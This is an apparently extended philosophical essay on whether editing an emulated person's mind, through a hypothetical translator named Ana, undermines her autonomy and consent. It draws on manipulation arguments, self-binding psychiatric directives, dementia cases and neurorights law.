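In Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after much thought, she values philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann, give Beth the same values overnight and erase her competing ones. When Beth reflects on her new life, she endorses it fully.

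Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitude to those values, so Frankfurt's test can't distinguish between the two women. Mele thinks Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, because Beth acquired her values in a way that bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. In a later version, manipulators turn Beth, a kind woman, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many people take such cases to show that responsibility depends on a person's history as well as on her present state of mind.

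People also acquire many ordinary values without much thought, which is a difficulty for Mele. They fall in love, or have a baby and find their priorities changed within a week, partly because of hormones. We don't usually deny that such a parent's devotion is their own.

Mele's defenders can answer that the new parent still has her old values and can weigh the baby against them, whereas the dean removed any values that might have led Beth to object. That seems to me the right distinction, and it is a matter of degree.

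If the company gave Ana a new affection for the director but left her love for her sister and her memory of the promise intact, she could still decide that he didn't deserve her affection. The more of her own memories and motives the company removed, the less she would have to judge him by.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters that a person made the change. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a man called Plum whose character and ways of thinking come from random radio signals sent by a machine that nobody designed or controls. If he seems no freer than a victim of brainwashers, then bypassing undermines freedom even without a brainwasher. A memory fault might happen to give Ana exactly the loyalty the company wanted. Her loyalty would be no more her own than an edited one, but nobody would have wronged her by causing it. So whether Ana acts freely and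 whether the company wronged her are separate questions.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that people lack the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, at least if earlier causes determine everything they do. He describes four versions of a murder committed by a man called Plum. In each, Plum endorses his desires, responds to reasons and can control himself by thinking about what is right.

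1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. It makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists built Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made him reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

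Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case, and that no two successive cases differ in a relevant way. If so, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Applied to Ana, the argument implies that her old trust in her sister was no freer than her new devotion to the director.

One reply is that the cases differ. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in the first case Plum doesn't even act intentionally. He compares it with Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and produces the matching movements himself. The man's body moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. The argument is convincing if the company adjusts Ana before each decision. It helps less with an edit the company made months ago and then left alone,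 which is closer to Pereboom's second case.

The other kind of reply accepts that the cases are alike and denies that Plum is free of responsibility in the first case. McKenna (2014) takes this line in *Resisting the manipulation argument* and admits that it means resisting an attractive intuition. The reply is easier to accept once we understand why people have the intuition. Sripada sets out two explanations in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* People may be reacting to the victim's lack of ultimate control, or to the damage that manipulation does to the victim's mental capacities. An edit that left Ana able to think badly of the director would damage her capacities less than one that made her unable to criticize him even in thought.

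Even if Pereboom is right that nobody's desires are free in his sense, that does little to justify what the company did. Ana still had desires that mattered to her, and the company overrode them. Similarly, taking someone's property against her will is still theft, even if earlier causes determined what she wanted to keep.

### Preferences that fit the cage

Ana might also have come to like her work without any edit. People with few options often stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call forming adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster based his model on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference changes without his awareness, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

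Elster's account explains why satisfaction can be poor evidence that an arrangement is fair. If Ana stops wanting to leave only because she can't, her contentment does nothing to justify keeping her. The same doubt applies to an edited preference, but in that case the company changed the preference on purpose and for its own benefit.

Serene Khader worried that this sort of reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss what poor and oppressed people say they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she proposed a narrower definition. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better ones. She thought outsiders should respond by improving people's options and talking to them, without assuming that they can't make their own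 choices.

Khader's approach would suit an Ana who had merely resigned herself to work. Someone could give her a holiday with her sister and ask her again. But after a thorough edit, Ana's devotion might survive any number of holidays, and it would then fail the last part of Khader's definition. The more complete the edit, the less its result would look like an adaptive preference, though it would hardly be less troubling. Khader was writing about people shaped by their circumstances, for whom better circumstances can usually show what has been suppressed.

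### Building a servant and converting one

In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen argued that it could be permissible to design robots as intelligent as we are that enjoy working for people. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants by doing laundry. Its makers chose its desires, but nobody else chooses their own basic desires either, and the robot had no earlier plans for its makers to frustrate. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman likewise tentatively suggest that giving an AI specific motives is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be.

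Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that a contented servant may have too low an opinion of itself. In a 2020 essay, they argued that designers should give any AI with a human being's moral importance a proper appreciation of its own worth. One of their examples is a space probe with a humanlike mind, built to want nothing more than a mission that ends with its death in the Sun. They are troubled that its makers have arranged for it to undervalue its own life, so its eagerness can't justify sending it.

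Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argued that people who create such beings owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. A parent who raised a daughter to think she existed for the parent's convenience would have failed her, however cheerful she was. Petersen's defence survives this objection only for servants who know they matter as much as the people they serve, and who can change their minds. Many employers would find such servants less attractive.

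Even if Petersen is right about new minds, his argument doesn't cover Ana. The laundry robot never wanted anything else, but Ana wanted to stop work and see her sister, and the company changed those wants because they stood in its way.

Editing Ana's saved state before starting it would still alter her, just as editing a woman in her sleep would, even though nobody would be awake to object. The saved state already contains Ana's plans, and ordinarily she would resume them as soon as the program started. The company might claim that it had built a new and willing worker, as in Petersen's case, but even if the edit did produce a different person, the company would have a creator's duties towards her.

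### If only welfare counts

Someone might object that Ana used to be miserable at work and is now happy. If only welfare matters morally, it is hard to see what she has to complain about. Whether she has a complaint then depends on what welfare is, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) shows how easily engineered minds could count as well off under the main theories.

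An edit can give a person welfare directly if welfare is pleasure, or give them wants that are easy to meet if welfare is getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers count only desires that the person endorses, but a designer could add the endorsement too. Other theories say that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whatever they feel about them. On those theories, the edit might have left Ana worse off if she no longer cared about her sister, though her translations would still count as achievements.

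Nozick gave the standard objection to the pleasure theory in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as though we had. Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. Part of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be attachment to the life one already has. This does little for the company's case, because Ana also had a life to be attached to.

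The desire theory is unclear about whose desires count. Before the edit, Ana wants to leave and wants to go on wanting it. Afterwards she wants to stay. If only present desires matter, the company can always make its actions right by editing her desires first. If past desires matter too, the edit frustrated one of her strongest, and her new satisfactions have to outweigh that loss, but there is no agreed way to compare them.

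Someone who thinks only welfare matters could accept that the edit benefited Ana and still condemn the company, because it could have made her happy by releasing her and its search for the edit may have made many other copies suffer. Bostrom and Shulman say we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created, because a designer could engineer the approval. For the same reason, we shouldn't rely on the edited Ana's approval if she says she is glad while something in her is still in distress.

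### Who answers for what she does?

Suppose the director asks Ana to leave a safety warning out of a translated manual. She knows someone may get hurt, and she does it happily.

The director is responsible for giving the order. The company is also responsible, even if nobody there foresaw this particular order, because it removed the scruples that would have made Ana refuse. Blaming them need not reduce Ana's responsibility, just as arresting a paid killer's client doesn't make the killer less guilty.

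It is less clear whether she shares responsibility. Frankfurt would hold her responsible because she endorses the motives she acts on. Mele's answer would depend on whether the edit left her able to resist. Pereboom would say that neither she nor the director deserves blame, but that other people may still stop them both and try to change how they behave.

Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows wouldn't excuse him for killing a person, because the harm he avoids is too small. Ana faces no such threat, so a court couldn't weigh her edited loyalty in the same way, but it could ask how far that loyalty goes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tie responsibility to whether a person's way of deciding responds to reasons, and an examiner could test this on branches of the edited Ana. If she would leave out a warning about a loose handle but not one about a fatal shock, she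 can still respond to moral reasons and probably bears some responsibility. If she would leave out anything the director asked her to, it makes more sense to treat her as the company's instrument.

Her responsibility could also grow over time if she learns about the edit, has a real chance to reconsider and still chooses to hide warnings for the director. But a court should be slow to excuse the company on that ground. If the law blamed only the person who carried out the order, a company could edit a copy so that she would commit a crime, hand her over for punishment and start another from the same file.

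## Can anyone consent to having their own mind edited?

Suppose Ana's sister dies before the year is up. Ana can't concentrate, and she cries between pages. This time the company asks first. It offers her an edit that would take the grief away and tells her she is free to refuse. Few would say a doctor wrongs a patient by prescribing antidepressants she asked for, so it would be odd to rule out every edit. But the company gains if Ana gets back to work, and her sister was one of her main reasons for wanting to leave.

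### What consent normally requires

In medical ethics, consent usually has four requirements. The patient must be able to understand the choice and reason about it, which doctors call capacity. Someone must have told her what the treatment does, what might go wrong and what else she could choose. She must decide without threats or improper pressure. And she must be free to change her mind, at least until it is too late to stop the treatment.

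A controller can interfere with an emulated person's capacity to consent, because it can alter their mind before asking them. The company could lift Ana's mood slightly on the morning of the offer, or start her from a state saved at the end of a sleepless night.

Ana could be better informed than a patient in ordinary medicine. If the company has already tried the edit on many of her branches, it can tell her how often the edit failed in minds exactly like hers. But if the company found the edit by black-box search, it knows only that the edit passed certain tests, and it can't warn her about changes it never looked for.

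Pressure is hard to remove even when nobody makes a threat. Ana knows that a translator who can't work costs money to run, and that the people making the offer can turn her off. The Michigan judges in the Kaimowitz case similarly doubted that a detained man could consent freely when he needed his doctors' approval to be released.

Editing most weakens the power to withdraw consent. Someone who dislikes an antidepressant can stop taking it, but after an edit, only the person it produced can withdraw, and she may not want to. Bostrom and Shulman describe how this could happen without bad intent. People misjudge what a change in their motives will do to them, then refuse to reverse it because their new motives give them a reason to keep it.

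Bostrom and Shulman also say that informed consent is an unreliable protection when somebody has engineered the consent, or when one unusually compliant person copies herself into an enormous exploited workforce. In the second case, every copy may agree sincerely without anyone having tampered with her mind, and the result could still be bad for all of them.

### Ulysses contracts

A Ulysses contract is an instruction that binds a person's later self even if that self objects. The name comes from Homer's story, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Psychiatrists call their version a self-binding directive. A patient writes it while well, instructing doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she then refuses.

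Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* describes the current rules, which date from 2020, and compares the Netherlands with two other European countries, neither of which has explicit provisions. The patient must be at least 16 and have capacity, which an independent physician has to confirm. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her. It must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, specify the treatment, set a maximum length and state when the treatment has to stop.

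Getting legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which defeats much of the purpose if the patient wanted help at the first signs of mania. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, report that critics have called the whole compulsory care law a "bureaucratic monster". Nauta and Meynen still value its idea that doctors may sometimes use force to restore a patient's autonomy as well as to prevent harm.

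Few Dutch patients have a directive. In an interview study, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to seven who did, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that doctors could now admit her early, whereas before they had to wait until she was dangerous, which she never became. A psychologist described a woman whose hospital stay could double if staff delayed her medication. The policy expert said that some patients with a directive never needed force, because having it gave them enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. The seven patients probably think better of directives than most patients would, since the researchers found them through the professionals who treated them.

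*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of a British charity, who did not need to have a directive to take part. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought such a directive was a good idea. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them gave.

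| View | People | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts my thinking (411 people) |
| Unsure | 37 (7%) | Practical problems with writing or using a directive (36) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (33) |

Many of those in favour described a definite switch between two states and regarded only one as themselves. One person already had an arrangement that let staff detain them if necessary, and said it "gives back the power to me". But 26 of the 65 opponents thought that what they want when ill is also valid. One of them enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected no psychiatrist would believe this.

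The survey has serious limits. Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed it, and most of the 565 were white British women. People who were unsure explained their answers about half as often as the rest, which is partly why support looks higher among the 565 than among all 932. The question asked whether an advance plan should be "respected" if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, and did not mention force. Van Melle and colleagues also report that fewer people, 69%, would want such a clause in their own plan. Even so, the survey is good evidence that many people with experience of severe illness see a binding instruction as a way to control their own lives.

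That reasoning depends on the illness coming and going. The patient who signs has usually been ill and recovered before, so she knows both states. After the next episode she will recover again, and can then complain about how doctors treated her or revoke the directive. An edit, however, may be permanent. If Ana signs an instruction that says "remove my grief even if I later object" and the edit never wears off, she will not return to her earlier state and be able to judge from there whether it was a good idea. The comparison works better for a temporary edit, such as a simulated drug that the company must withdraw after six weeks.

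A controller might also create the conditions that bring the contract into force, whereas Ulysses's crew had no control over the Sirens. Suppose Ana agrees that the company may edit her if she falls into despair. The company decides how much she works, whom she talks to and what news reaches her, so it could drive her to despair and then use her agreement to justify the edit.

Ana might want the opposite contract, which says "never edit me, even if I ask you to". Dutch law is less helpful here. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that since 1995 people in the Netherlands have been able to refuse medical treatment in advance, but doctors can override the refusal if a mental health condition creates a risk of serious harm. A similar exception for emulations would be dangerous if the controller could decide what counts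 as harm.

### The earlier self against the later one

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She painted the same picture again and again and read mysteries without following the story, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed a document asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, should her doctors let her die, even though she is happy?

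Dworkin thought Margo's earlier wishes should be followed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he would respect the view she formed when she could.

Rebecca Dresser, also a legal scholar, disagreed in a 1995 reply. She pointed out that healthy people know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that a patient who has forgotten her old values can't learn anything new about them and revise her instructions. Many people also care more about their daily experience than about the shape of their lives. Dresser thought the law should protect the patient as she is now. Agnieszka Jaworska later added that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them,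 even when they need help to act on those values.

Suppose that Ana had left a directive: "If I ever become devoted to the director, assume that someone has edited me and restore me from my saved state." The edited Ana is as contented as Margo and begs everyone to ignore it. Dworkin's argument for following a person's earlier wishes applies to people who have lost the capacity to judge their own lives, but the edited Ana has her full intelligence and can explain at length why she wants to stay. A competent person may ordinarily cancel her old instructions. To use Dworkin's argument against her, someone would have to show that the edit had damaged her capacity, perhaps by removing every value that could have given her a reason to oppose the director.

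Derek Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman is closer to Ana's case, because neither self is ill. The young nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

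Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that the promise still bound her, since she had made it to the young man and only he, not the older man her husband had become, could release her. But people also grow wiser. If the same rule always applied, a student could sign away her right to change her religion or party for the rest of her life, and her friends would have to enforce that agreement against her when she was sixty.

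A person's earlier self has a stronger claim against an edit than the nobleman's earlier self had against his change of mind. His ideals faded through experience, which might have taught him something about land or peasants. The party that profits from Ana's devotion edited it into her, and the edit taught her nothing. So a directive against edits that other people impose deserves more weight than one against changing one's own mind. The nobleman also gave someone else the power to revoke his arrangement, which suggests a practical protection for Ana. She could give a friend a key needed to restart her from an altered state, though this would work only if the company's hardware really required the key.

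In a Dutch case, courts considered a written request that the patient's later self seemed to resist. A 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia had asked in writing for euthanasia, but her wording left some doubt about when she wanted it. In 2016 a nursing home doctor put a sedative in her coffee. The woman moved while the doctor gave her the lethal drugs, and her family held her. Prosecutors charged the doctor with breaking the euthanasia law, but a court in The Hague acquitted the doctor. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express her will.

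The court sided with the earlier self only under certain conditions. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor must take account of behaviour suggesting that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the directive. A happy patient like Margo would not qualify. A similar rule for emulations would leave a contented Ana as she is, whatever her directive said, so a controller could defeat the directive by making her happy.

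### "You'll thank me later"

The company might claim that Ana will be glad afterwards, and so not ask her beforehand. Alan Stone, an American psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, made a similar argument about psychiatric patients in 1975. He proposed that courts should commit someone to hospital only if she had a severe illness that caused great distress, doctors had an effective treatment, the illness had impaired her ability to accept it, and a reasonable person would accept it. He called this the "thank you" theory, because a patient treated under those conditions ought to be grateful once she recovered.

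Many psychiatric patients later agree that they needed to be in hospital. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, and 267 of them again four to eight weeks after they left. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. In a study across ten European countries, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, 62.6% of 1,353 involuntary patients approved of their admission three months later. The figure was 57.7% among those staff had medicated by force and 64.6% among the rest.

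Results vary a good deal. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their admission justified or the treatment beneficial. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* mentions an English study in which 40% still felt a year later that their admission was justified. Patients who agree that they needed treatment are not always grateful for it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there. About a third of the patients in both the American and the European study had no follow-up interview, and they may have been angrier than those who did.

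These figures are evidence because patients could have answered otherwise, and many did. How much someone's approval shows depends on a ratio:

P(she approves, if the treatment served her interests) / P(she approves, if it did not).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the patients whom treatment served approve afterwards, and 40% of the others do. The ratio is 2, so if the chance that treatment served a patient was 50% before she spoke, her approval raises it to about 67%. If the edit itself makes Ana approve, she will approve whether or not it served her, so the ratio is 1 and her approval leaves the chance at 50%. Her disapproval would still be very informative, because if she hated the result even after an edit designed to please her, something would have gone badly wrong.

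Later approval can be a poor reason for a choice even when nobody has arranged that approval. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives the example of parents who could cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, they will probably come to love their child as he is and be glad of the life he has. That doesn't give them a good reason to leave him deaf now. Similarly, Ana might be glad of her edited life simply because it had become hers.

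### Choosing what to want

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks how anyone can choose sensibly to become a different sort of person. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that being a vampire is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it. You can't imagine what it would be like, and the change would alter what you care about, so you can't tell from their happiness whether you, as you are now, have reason to join them. Paul thinks having a first child is a real-life choice of this kind.

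One reply is to rely on evidence about other people. If nearly everyone like you is happy afterwards, perhaps you don't need to be able to imagine the change. Paul objects that this means setting aside your own point of view in a decision about your own life. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new self would be like.

Branching would remove part of the difficulty. Ana could send a branch through the edit and ask her what it was like. The branch would be more similar to Ana than any vampire is to his friend. Ana knows what it was like not to grieve, since she lived that way until her sister died, but she doesn't know what it would be like to remember the death and feel little about it. If the branch says that she is content and hardly thinks about her sister, the report may be accurate and still horrify Ana. Sending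 more branches wouldn't settle whether she should judge the new life by her present values or by the ones she would have afterwards.

### Removing Ana's grief

Suppose the company really wants Ana's consent to be valid. It could add several safeguards, and the obvious ones all run into trouble.

The company might begin by asking Ana to agree to one specific edit. "Remove your grief" is too vague, because it could mean dulling the pain, erasing her memory of the death or ending the love that makes the death painful. A proper offer would describe the intended effect, list the risks the company has found, and record the exact changes in a file that nobody can alter after she signs. But Ana would still be agreeing to a description of the edit, and the company would be applying the file. If nobody fully understands how the changes in the file relate to the effect described, she could agree to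 lose some pain and also lose part of her patience with unhappy people.

She would also be only one of the people whom the company could ask. If she refuses, it can restore her from the state saved before the offer and ask again, at a different hour or with different words. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one agreement in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a yes, the company has a 63% chance of getting one within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. The copy who agrees has not lied or misunderstood, and she doesn't know about the refusals. A tamper-proof record of every offer would help, especially if the rules barred the company from asking again for some months after the first refusal. Alternatively, the company could fix the number of copies beforehand, ask them all and go ahead only if most agree. That would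 show how settled her wish is, but the majority would override the copies who refused, unless the company edited only those who agreed.

A trial on a branch would give Ana better information. Suppose she agrees, and the company makes two of her and edits one. Both remember agreeing before the split, but the edited branch is now a separate person. If the trial goes badly, the edited branch suffers. If it goes well, she may want to keep living, and the company has to decide whether to keep running two translators or delete one who is happy and asks to live. Ana might have promised beforehand that whichever branch she turned out to be would accept deletion. That would be a Ulysses contract binding her later self to accept death, and Ana, who was grieving when she signed it, would have known little about how much the edited branch would want to live.

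The unedited branch could then act as reviewer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind might approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. The reviewer has Ana's old values and unedited judgement, but she is still grieving. She might be disgusted that her twin can laugh a month after the funeral, or so desperate for relief that she would approve anything. If she vetoes the edit, someone has to impose the veto on an edited woman who doesn't accept it. And a company that holds every copy can choose what the reviewer sees, or edit her as well.

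Restoring a saved state would let Ana go back, but she would lose everything she had experienced since. Reversing only the edit would keep her later memories, but she would have formed them, and perhaps made friends and plans, as someone who wasn't grieving. She might end up different from both the original Ana and the edited one. A clean reversal is most likely soon after the edit, when she has had little time to learn whether it was a mistake.

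Someone has to hold the right to reverse the edit. If only the edited Ana can use it, she probably won't, since few people would ask for their grief back. Her reluctance would look the same whether the edit had healed her or removed the part of her that would have objected. If the company can use it, the right becomes another means of control. A friend outside the company would be a better choice, but might miss the old Ana and be unfair to the new one.

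An edit with an end date would deal with some of this. The company would withdraw it after, say, three months, and Ana, grieving again but remembering those months, would decide whether to renew it. She would know both conditions, as a recovered psychiatric patient does, and would have her old values back when she chose. But for those three months she would know that the pain was coming back, and on the last day she might beg the company not to withdraw the edit. The method also works only for edits that leave her memories in order and that the company can really undo, so it suits a change of mood better than a change of loyalty.

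### One writer's rules for editing an upload

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a short work of fiction from 2015 by a writer known online as DataPacRat, puts several of these safeguards into a contract. In the story, technicians scan LoadBear's frozen brain in 2037. To make his survival more likely, his copies let anyone download and run him for free on certain conditions. The user must give him uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list. Nobody may edit him without his permission, unless a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary. Restoring him to an earlier state also requires his prior consent, because it is much the same as deleting the running copy. Agreements he makes while drunk are not valid.

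LoadBear will consider even an extreme edit if someone asks him first. If nobody asks, he treats an edit such as "love me!" as deletion and replacement by another program, and will almost certainly resist. He would probably accept an irreversible upgrade only if he could branch first, so that one copy goes on without it. If he is bad at a job, he may suggest testing irreversible changes on extra copies to find out which are safe.

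The rules are sensible but leave gaps. The FAQ says LoadBear will readily agree to most edits, since he wants to be run at least as much as users want to run him. That desire is also a reason to doubt his consent, because his user can slow him down or delete him. The FAQ also doesn't explain what happens to the extra copies used in trials if the changes harm them. When LoadBear agrees to such trials in advance, he accepts risks that a later copy will have to bear.

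The contract also cannot protect copies whom nobody outside knows about. In the story, a trafficking ring runs LoadBear in secret and edits him so that he won't report its crimes when it rents him out. The edits fail, police raid the ring, and twenty altered copies survive. They live at slow speed in safe surroundings while researchers look for a cure. The cure would be another edit, and if the altered copies refused it, the researchers would have to decide whether to respect that refusal or the wishes LoadBear had before he was altered.

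## Would existing or proposed rights protect an emulated mind from editing?

LoadBear's contract protects him only if a court will enforce it, and no court has had to decide whether an emulation has any rights. Lawyers and ethicists have spent more than a decade working out a right for people with ordinary brains not to have their minds altered. They were thinking of brain implants and stimulators, not emulations, but their proposals, often called neurorights, are still the closest thing in law to a ban on what the company did to Ana.

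### Four rights for the brain

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights. Cognitive liberty, in the form they defend, is the right to refuse the coercive use of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects information recorded from the brain and the brain activity that produces it. The other two rights deal with changing a mind.

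An action threatens mental integrity, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. it directly accesses and manipulates the signals in someone's nervous system;
2. that person has not given informed consent;
3. it causes physical or psychological harm.

Their examples include a hacker who takes over a brain-controlled wheelchair and a criminal who erases a victim's memories so that she can't identify him. Deleting Ana's memory of the company's promise looks much like the second example.

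The right to psychological continuity forbids others to change someone's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices without consent. (Parfit used the same phrase for a relation between a person at two times.) An edit can violate this right without causing harm. If an edit left Ana happy and devoted to her director, it might therefore violate her right to psychological continuity but not her right to mental integrity. Ienca and Andorno mention an experiment in which magnetic stimulation made people respond more positively to criticism of their country, and they worry that authoritarian governments could use such methods to secure political obedience.

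By definition, consent removes the wrong under both rights, but some of Ienca and Andorno's examples complicate this. They say deep brain stimulation can raise a question of mental integrity if the harm is out of proportion to the benefit, even though patients always agree to it. If an implant changes a child's personality in a way that disturbs him, parents who refuse to have it removed might be violating his right to continuity. Initial consent may therefore not cover everything that follows, which would help Ana if she had agreed to lose her grief and lost more than she expected. Neither right has to be absolute, and Ienca and Andorno leave open exceptions for persistent violent offenders.

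### A crime against minds

Three years earlier, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had argued that severe interference with another person's mind should be a criminal offence. They began from the oddity that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime, but deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't (quoted in Douglas and Forsberg, 2021, *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*). Their cases include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online shop that uses subliminal images, and someone who secretly alters a person's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

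Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct from indirect interventions. An indirect one, such as an argument or an advertisement, reaches people through their senses, and they usually have some chance to question it. A direct one, such as a drug or an electric current, bypasses the senses and leaves little or no such chance. Direct interventions are therefore the clearest candidates for punishment, although some indirect ones, such as subliminal images, could count too.

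Writing a new loyalty into Ana's stored state would be a direct intervention. If the company instead spent months showing her a false world in which the director was always kind, the manipulation would be indirect, so it would not meet Ienca and Andorno's first condition for a violation of mental integrity. Bublitz and Merkel's approach works better here because they ask whether an interference undermines a person's control over her own mind, and a company that supplies everything Ana sees leaves her very little to check its story against.

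A criminal offence would also help someone in her position because it would bind the company itself, whereas human rights mainly bind states. Prosecutors can often act without a complaint from the victim, which matters when the victim says she is happy.

### What the law covers in 2026

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that legislation specially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, relied on it to sue the American company Emotiv. He had used its headset, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and the company had kept his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The case concerned what a company may store, and nobody claimed that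 the headset had altered Girardi's mind.

European law is more relevant to editing. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. The older European Convention on Human Rights does not mention mental integrity, but the court that applies it treats this right as part of respect for private life. Case law is still scarce, according to Ligthart's *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025). The cases he describes involve harms such as bullying at school, threats of violence and defamation in the press, not changes to anybody's brain.

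In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that it is not legally binding, though it addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* mostly describes measures on privacy and fair access to treatment, but the Recommendation also warns about products that can influence behaviour or make people dependent on them.

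At least four U.S. states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. California's definition covers information from measuring a person's nervous system activity. These laws govern what companies do with the measurements.

| Measure | Does it limit altering a mind? | Does it limit collecting data about one? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's 2021 amendment | Yes, but it leaves the details to later legislation | Yes |
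| *Girardi v. Emotiv* | No | Yes |
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Yes, in general terms | No, though Article 8 protects personal data |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Only as advice | Only as advice |
| US state laws on neural data | No | Yes |

The most specific and enforceable of these rules are understandably about data, since companies already sell headsets that record brain activity but not devices that can rewrite a person's loyalties.

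### Are new rights needed?

Some lawyers doubt that new rights are needed to protect the mind. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, wants to establish what existing human rights protect before new ones are added. Susie Alegre has argued that the right to freedom of thought, which allows no exceptions, already includes a right not to have one's thoughts manipulated. In American law, Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, uses a right against direct and forcible manipulation of the mind to explain why a thought alone can't be a crime. He argues that a state may punish only what it could rightly stop by force, and that it has no right to forcibly manipulate anyone's mind. The Michigan judges in the Kaimowitz case also relied on existing rights to protect a patient's mind.

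Critics add that if everything desirable becomes a human right, people will stop taking human rights seriously. Ienca and Andorno answer that international declarations responded to genetic testing both by adapting old rights, such as privacy, and by recognising a new one, the right not to know one's own genetic information. They think neurotechnology calls for the same mixture. The critics seem to be right about mental integrity, since European judges already recognise it and could develop it case by case. The case for a separate right to continuity is stronger, because that right would cover a wrong that a harm-based right would miss.

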